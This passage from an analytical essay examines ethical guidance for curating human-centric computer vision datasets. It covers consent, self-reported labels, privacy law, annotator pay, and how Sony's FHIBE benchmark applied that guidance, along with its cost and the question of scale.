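Grouping people by the ancestry they report can also understate how much a model's performance depends on skin color. A pedestrian detector receives only an image, with no information about how the person in it identifies. Suppose it misses 20% of people with darker skin and 10% of people with lighter skin. If 60% of the people with ancestors in one region have darker skin, and 20% of those with ancestors in another region do, the detector will miss 16% of the first group and 12% of the second. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage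 points to 4, even though everyone has described their ancestry correctly.

Andrews and colleagues deal with this by adding phenotypic attributes, which they call "objective" measures of diversity. This works well for skin colour, height or hair, but "objective" is an overstatement. When they discuss annotators, they reject the idea that labelling visual categories is objective, and they cite a study of how subjective skin tone labels are. A measurement with a calibrated camera would be closer to objective than either the person's own description or an annotator's.

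Phenotypic attributes are less useful for studying biases that depend on an overall impression. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" notes that people infer gender and race from posture and clothing as well as physical traits. A model trained on captions that people wrote may have learned to do the same. Image captioning models, for example, have relied on activities such as shopping and laundry to decide whether to write "man" or "woman". A researcher studying this may want to know how people generally perceive the person in the picture, which a list of physical traits does not provide.

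But perceived labels would be the wrong standard for judging the captions. If a woman with short hair gets the caption "a man crossing the road", annotators who also take her for a man would mark it as correct. Only asking her would reveal the mistake. Self-description is therefore a better way to identify the people a system fails, although their appearance often explains the failures.

A team could collect both self-reported labels and annotators' impressions, with people's consent, and mark the impressions clearly as such. The paper's main text recommends only self-reported labels, but its checklist makes some allowance for inferred labels by asking teams that use them to explain why.

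### Privacy and being counted

People may have good reasons not to share this much information. Andrews and colleagues mention African Americans' historical mistrust of clinical research and the stigma some women face for being photographed. They respond, drawing on earlier work by Xiang, that remaining "unseen" does not protect anyone from being "mis-seen". For example, someone who stays out of the pedestrian dataset still has to cross the road in front of cars that use the detector.

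This argument is strong when a system protects people, but much weaker when it is used for surveillance. A Uyghur whom the police are looking for may be safer if face recognition works badly on Uyghurs. Even with a pedestrian detector, those who join the dataset bear the privacy risk, while everyone in their group benefits. The argument gives a team reason to explain the benefits and reduce the risks, but it does not oblige anyone to take part.

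Datasets also tend to leave out older people and children from poor families when teams recruit only online, because these groups often lack internet access. If many developers use datasets with the same gaps, their systems may all fail the same people, who then have no better product to use.

Collecting sensitive information also has to be legal. UK and EU law give extra protection to data about racial or ethnic origin and health, among other things. That protection covers disability and, in many cases, ancestry, but not age. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" cites ICO guidance to show that organisations may collect such data for fairness purposes, and they still may, subject to conditions.

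In the UK, a developer who uses sensitive data to test AI for discrimination needs an ordinary lawful basis and also one of the conditions for sensitive data, such as explicit consent. None of these conditions is specifically about such testing, according to the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*. However, the *Data Protection Act 2018* has one condition for checking whether certain groups receive equal opportunities or treatment, and another for research. The ICO gives the example of a university researcher who assigns racial labels to an existing dataset of faces to test face recognition, relying on the research condition and not on the consent of the people pictured. British law can thus allow a practice that Andrews and colleagues advise against.

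The ICO also tells developers to balance their work on bias against the duty to collect no more data than they need. Extra data is likely to be appropriate if it is useful for protecting minorities. In the pedestrian dataset, height would easily pass this test, but eye colour, which is also on the paper's list, would not, because it can hardly affect images taken from 35 metres away.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct harmful bias. The change, made through a new Article 4a, entered into force on 27 July, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems could use the exception. Now providers of other AI systems and models can use it too, as can organisations that deploy AI, but only where strictly necessary for that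 purpose. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for this limit in January, as the National Law Review reported. The wider exception does not require anyone to test for bias, although providers of high-risk systems have separate obligations to look for it.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These conditions suit a company checking its own product, but not an evaluation dataset that its creators want to share with other developers and keep for years. Explicit consent is a more natural legal basis for a shared dataset, and "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" already recommends it on ethical grounds.

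### The people who label the pictures

Even when people describe themselves, annotators still have to outline bodies, mark elbows and knees, and hide strangers in the background. Andrews and colleagues want creators to treat these workers as contributors whose judgement shapes the dataset. They recommend recording and reporting annotators' pronouns, age and ancestry, because a person's background can affect what they see in a picture. Only a few HCCV datasets provide such details.

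How much an annotator's background matters depends on the task. Two annotators from different countries may well disagree about whether a face looks angry. They are less likely to disagree about where a bare elbow is, though someone used to seeing saris or long robes may be better at locating a knee under one. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" does not distinguish between these kinds of task, so a team has to decide when an annotator's ancestry is worth asking about.

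Recording annotators' demographic information puts their privacy at risk. In a team of five, an age and a region of ancestry may be enough for colleagues or an employer to work out who gave which label. The checklist therefore includes questions about how a team will get annotators' consent to use their personal information and protect their privacy.

"Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" also objects to settling disagreements by majority vote. If three of five annotators label a face "angry" and two label it "concentrating", a majority vote records only "angry". The minority may be mistaken, or they may know better how people in the place pictured look when they concentrate. Keeping all five labels lets a tester check whether the split follows the annotators' backgrounds. The position of an elbow does have a right answer, and averaging several attempts will usually bring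 the label closer to it. A team can still keep the individual attempts, since storing them costs almost nothing.

Andrews and colleagues write that dataset creators often employ remote workers from disadvantaged regions, who work fast for low wages. They add that clients may refuse to pay for work based on quality criteria the workers cannot see, and that the way the work is organised prevents workers from unionising.

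The paper recommends paying every contributor more than the minimum hourly wage where they live, and still more for complex tasks. Clients often pay by the picture, so hourly pay depends on how fast people work. The annotators who outlined private details for the Visual Redactions dataset finished about ten pictures an hour. At that pace, 20 cents a picture comes to $2 an hour, and earning $12 an hour would take $1.20 a picture. If the client rejected a fifth of the work at that higher rate, the worker would earn only $9.60 an hour. A team therefore needs to time the task before it sets a rate, and to pay for honest work even when it cannot use the result.

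A minimum wage is also an uneven standard. It is very low in some countries, and others, such as Sweden, have no statutory minimum. "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" mentions the average hourly wage as an alternative. This might make the pool of contributors more diverse by attracting better-off people who would not take part for less.

Pay can be too high as well as too low, although the paper sets no upper limit. A large sum can tempt people to accept terms that are against their interests, as with the homeless recruits, and may lead them to hide a reason they should not take part. This applies mainly to the people in the pictures, whose faces may circulate long after they have spent the money. Annotators are paid for hours of work, so paying them well raises few ethical problems unless the work is harmful.

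Paying participants less is a poor solution because it leaves them with the same risk and less money. It would be better to reduce the risk, give people time to decide, and let them keep the payment if they later withdraw. If they had to repay it, those who had already spent it could not afford to withdraw.

The remaining advice covers day-to-day dealings with contributors. Creators should write instructions in plain language, which also reduces mistakes, and give workers a direct way to contact them. Anonymous feedback forms let annotators complain about a rejected task without fear of losing future work. However, creators do not have to act on the complaints, and the paper makes no recommendation on unions, though it lists the obstacles to forming them among the problems.

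Finally, "Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation" recommends that dataset creators document how they recruit and pay people, ideally with an ethics review. Such a review would be most useful before the team signs a contract with a labelling company, when reviewers can still ask what the workers themselves will be paid and the team can include a minimum rate in the contract.

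## What happened when Sony applied the advice: FHIBE, its cost and the question of scale

Sony AI began collecting pictures for its own evaluation dataset in April 2023, less than three months after the paper first appeared online. It released the dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. All six of the paper's authors are among FHIBE's 25 creators. The dataset's official description, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), cites the paper for how the team identified subgroups of people.

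FHIBE is the closest thing to a trial of the advice. The conditions were favourable, because the people who wrote the advice carried it out with a large company's money. Nearly all the information about how they did it comes from Sony.

The dataset consists of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 jurisdictions, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*. Each picture shows one or two people, photographed with their own phones or cameras. Annotators marked up to 33 points on each face and body and outlined regions such as a shoe or the skin of the face. Developers can therefore test software for posture estimation or person detection as well as face recognition, which most earlier fairness datasets did not allow. They may train models on the pictures only to develop tools that detect or reduce bias.

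*FHIBE: A New Standard for Ethical AI Evaluation*, an account by a member of the team, reports that the models Sony tested tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misgendered people based on their hairstyle and presentation. Sony could identify these errors because the people pictured had stated their own pronouns. BLIP-2, which can answer questions about pictures, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural places and crime.

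### Where Sony followed the paper

| Advice in the paper | What Sony did |
|---|---|
| Get explicit consent from everyone pictured | Had every participant sign a form |
| Use plain language | Provided all materials in English and tested people's English |
| Ask children for assent, and their guardians for consent | Excluded children |
| Let people describe themselves | Did so, but let quality checkers change some visible traits |
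| Publish only totals for disability and pregnancy | Did so, and also withheld individual heights and weights |
| Remove bystanders' whole bodies and revealing text | Did so, and replaced exact coordinates with a city and country |
| Pay more than the minimum wage, and more for complex tasks | Required at least the minimum wage |
| Get an ethics review | Got approval from an outside review board before collection began |
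| Offer a simple way to withdraw | Accepts requests by email or through a website |

Sony's record on defining FHIBE's purpose is mixed. It had particular tasks in mind and prohibited others, including emotion recognition and law enforcement. But in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) call FHIBE "general-purpose" and write that Sony did not create it for a specific context of use. The 2023 paper had criticised machine learning researchers for valuing general-purpose datasets.

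Before signing the consent form, recruits received a notice warning them that strangers might misuse their pictures, for example to make deepfakes. But some may not have understood what they were agreeing to. To show that they knew enough English, applicants had two attempts to answer two out of three multiple-choice questions correctly. If each question had four options, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 29% of the time.

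Using one language avoids the risk of poor translations. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, warn that these can distort instructions and even lead to breaches of contract over consent. But most people do not speak English, and in many countries those who do are probably better educated than average.

People can withdraw from FHIBE much more easily than from a scraped dataset. They can have some or all of their data removed and keep their payment. Sony has arranged to handle requests within 30 days. It then replaces the pictures, publishes a new version and emails users to ask them to delete the old one. Sony knows whom to contact because users must register and agree to the terms before downloading FHIBE. But it does not track what they do with the files, so it has to trust them to delete their copies.

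Participants also agreed that withdrawing would not affect publications, software or other technology that third parties had already derived from their data. The ban on training makes this less serious, because a trained model may retain traces of someone's picture, while a company that has only tested a detector on the picture can delete it and keep only a score.

### Who is missing

Besides children, Sony excluded adults whose illness or disability could seriously limit their ability to protect themselves. It also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Washington and Texas) that together have more than a quarter of the US population.

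Sony left these groups out although the paper had proposed a way to include children and vulnerable adults and, for the four states, had advised only against using certain software on bystanders who had not consented. Xiang, who led the project, told AIhub that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that their privacy and rights made doing so very complicated. Excluding children is defensible for a public dataset, since a child cannot foresee what having their face in it might mean decades later. But it also means Sony never tested the paper's advice on assent, and a carmaker cannot use FHIBE to find out whether its detector misses children.

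Among adults, Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups, each a combination of age, pronouns and ancestry. It ended up with fewer older people, and more people of African and Asian ancestry, than it intended. Lighter skin colours are under-represented, which is the opposite of the usual problem.

Even an equal split would have put only about 40 people in each group. If a detector misses 10% of people, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on how much its results vary between pictures of the same person, so small gaps would be hard to detect. FHIBE is more reliable for comparing large groups, such as everyone who uses "she" with everyone who uses "he".

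### How Sony handled labels and workers

Sony accepted people's own answers about their age, pronouns and ancestry. It also asked them to report visible traits such as apparent skin colour and hair type, but quality checkers could change these answers if they thought they were wrong. This may make the answers easier to compare, but it also means that Sony's description of the attributes as self-reported and "not guessed" is too simple.

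Withholding individual heights and weights goes further than the paper advised. It protects people's privacy, but it also prevents outside testers from using FHIBE to check whether a detector misses short people.

Sony's accounts conflict on whether it collected people's gender identity and biological sex. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet lists both among the attributes that people reported, but its more detailed table of the data collected includes pronouns and omits both. Xiang told AIhub that the team did not collect gender identity or biological sex because they can be sensitive. The list is probably a mistake. If it is correct, Sony holds more sensitive information than Xiang described.

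Four outside vendors recruited the participants and annotators. Sony required them to report what they would pay per hour, how many hours they would pay for, and how they had calculated both. If a country had no legal minimum wage, the vendor had to propose a rate for Sony to approve.

Sony also wanted annotators of varied ages, pronouns and ancestries, but some vendors could not supply them. According to Hutiri and Hoag's crowdwork sheet, Sony then accepted the vendors' "best effort". Sony held weekly question sessions with the vendors, and annotators could write to an email address on their consent form. The paper had also suggested anonymous feedback forms, but the crowdwork sheet does not mention them.

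### What the pictures cost

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, which brings the figure to $74 per image. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. If each of them spent the equivalent of six months on it and cost Sony $150,000 a year, their time would add almost $1.9 million, for a total of about $255 per image.

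When Andrews and colleagues discussed cost in 2023, they used the example of GeoDE, a much cheaper dataset of 62,000 crowdsourced pictures that cost $1.08 each. But GeoDE shows objects and contains no information that identifies anyone, so its creators did not have to deal with faces or arrange for people to withdraw their images years later.

FERET, a face dataset from the 1990s, is a closer comparison because the people in it agreed to be photographed. The US Department of Defense spent $6.5 million on it and got 14,126 images, according to *Cutting corners to recognize faces*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is about $460 per image, although the sum may have covered more than photography.

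Some datasets for training general image models contain billions of scraped pictures. A billion images would cost about $1.1 billion at GeoDE's price and $30 billion at FHIBE's price for collection alone. Using FHIBE's full cost of $74 per image would overestimate the total, at $74 billion, because a larger project would not need to rebuild its data platform for every 10,000 pictures.

The $30 billion is a rough guess. A training dataset would need fewer labels than FHIBE, and many of its pictures would not show people, but recruiting might become more expensive as the most willing people ran out. FHIBE has about five images per person, so a billion images at that rate would require some 190 million people. Even if the price fell by 95%, a billion images would cost $1.5 billion.

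### Whether the advice has to scale

Andrews and colleagues wrote their recommendations for evaluation datasets, which can be useful with thousands of images. They concede that the recommendations may not extend easily to datasets of a billion images, and the obvious objection is that almost nobody can afford to build a large training dataset this way. FHIBE's direct costs were $758,500, which is modest for a large technology company but far more than most university research groups can afford.

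The paper suggests that smaller organisations form data consortia to pool their money and expertise. This would work well for evaluation. Ten organisations could share the direct costs of a dataset like FHIBE for about $76,000 each, and all test their models on it. It would help much less with training, because ten members sharing a $30 billion dataset would still pay $3 billion each.

Andrews and colleagues also propose moving research funds away from methods that need enormous amounts of data. They quote a call to resist "scale thinking", roughly the habit of favouring whatever can grow most efficiently. The proposal challenges the assumption that developers need so much data, but it does not show how to build an equally capable model with less. A company that switched to a small dataset on its own might fall behind its competitors.

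A stronger reply is that scraping looks cheap partly because its price leaves out the harm to other people. Andrews and colleagues point out that large scraped datasets have included images of rape and racist stereotypes. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a popular scraped training dataset and found a significant amount of personally identifiable information, even though its creators had tried to remove it. These harms don't reduce the cost of obtaining consent, but the $30 billion figure doesn't include them, so it is an incomplete measure of the difference between the two methods.

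Data taken without consent can also be less useful than its defenders claim. In October 2026, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published *Training on Mass Surveillance Datasets Provides No Empirical Benefits* by A Pranav and Anne Lauscher. They studied datasets made from surveillance footage of pedestrians, students and shoppers, which researchers use to train software to recognise the same person on different cameras.

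The experiment compared models trained on this footage with a general image model without the extra training. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) reports that the footage did not improve pedestrian tracking across eight model designs and three tests, and that combining five datasets did not help. The trained models had learned to rely on the colour of people's clothes. Different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches.

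This is good evidence against building more datasets of that kind, but much weaker evidence against scraping in general, because developers usually train general image models on huge collections of web images. The surveillance footage may have been unnecessary only because developers had already trained a model on another large dataset.

Xiang told AIhub she hopes that some researchers will learn to train models on smaller datasets while others find ways to collect more data ethically, so that the two efforts might "meet in the middle". FHIBE should make ethical collection somewhat easier, since other teams can copy its procedures. It does not test whether smaller datasets are enough for training, because nobody is allowed to use it to train a general model.

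### Whether others have adopted it

The interviews by Zhao and colleagues help explain why adoption might be slow. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they spoke to 30 people who had created datasets with fairness in mind, including language datasets. Money was a problem at every stage. One creator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans, and still had trouble recruiting them. Others complained that their field gives datasets little credit and values new models more.

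Few interviewees knew much about existing guidelines, and one could not remember seeing any for collecting fair datasets. Awareness is probably even lower among people who have never tried to build such a dataset. Another interviewee could not find out exactly what a vendor paid its workers because the vendor treated the information as confidential. Sony avoided this problem by requiring pay reports, but a university group with a small order may have less bargaining power. Sony funded the study, which shares three authors with the 2023 paper. Most interviewees were from North America or Europe.

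Two reviews describe common practice up to the time the paper came out. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers from the conference's dataset track between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 57% relied on existing data and only 40% discussed ethics or possible harms. The share with a datasheet rose from 48% in 2021 to 62% in 2022, then fell to 53% in 2023. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues) assessed 60 datasets from the same years and called for better documentation of ethical considerations.

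The figures from both reviews are most useful as a baseline for a later study. They cannot show whether the paper changed anything, because it was presented at the last of these conferences. Both reviews also cover many kinds of data besides pictures of people.

Projects from 2026 show that the practices the paper criticised continue, though a handful of examples cannot show how common they are:

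- Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, added labels to an existing face dataset so that developers could use it to test for fairness.
- The creators of the dataset in *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) used Flickr pictures without asking the people in them, partly because the licences allow redistribution.
- *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026) presents software for hiding people's identities, which its developers test on FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild, among other datasets.
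- The researchers behind *PCHMR* (2026), a study of software that reconstructs body shapes, used footage of identifiable people who had not agreed to be in a research dataset. They call this the most sensitive aspect of their work, and released their code but not the footage.

An audit from November 2026 shows why developers still use old data. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* tested six models that look for signs of tiredness in drivers' faces. It used about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, and five annotators labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity and gender. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men.

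Andrews and colleagues advise against both the reuse and the guessed labels. But FHIBE was not designed to test drowsiness detection, and waiting for a suitable dataset collected with consent would have left the problem undiscovered.

Other researchers use generated images of people instead of photographs. *Melange* (2026) introduces 126,400 synthetic images for testing whether AI models rely on stereotypes, about twelve times as many images as FHIBE has. *MIBE* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, also uses invented people instead of personal photographs from the web. Generating images costs much less and requires nobody to pose, but the models that produce them may have been trained on scraped photographs.

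Synthetic images of people work well for testing how a person's appearance affects a model's output, because researchers can change one trait and keep the rest of the picture the same. They work less well for checking whether a detector misses real pedestrians, because a generator may draw older people or dark skin inaccurately, and there is no real subject who can correct the label.
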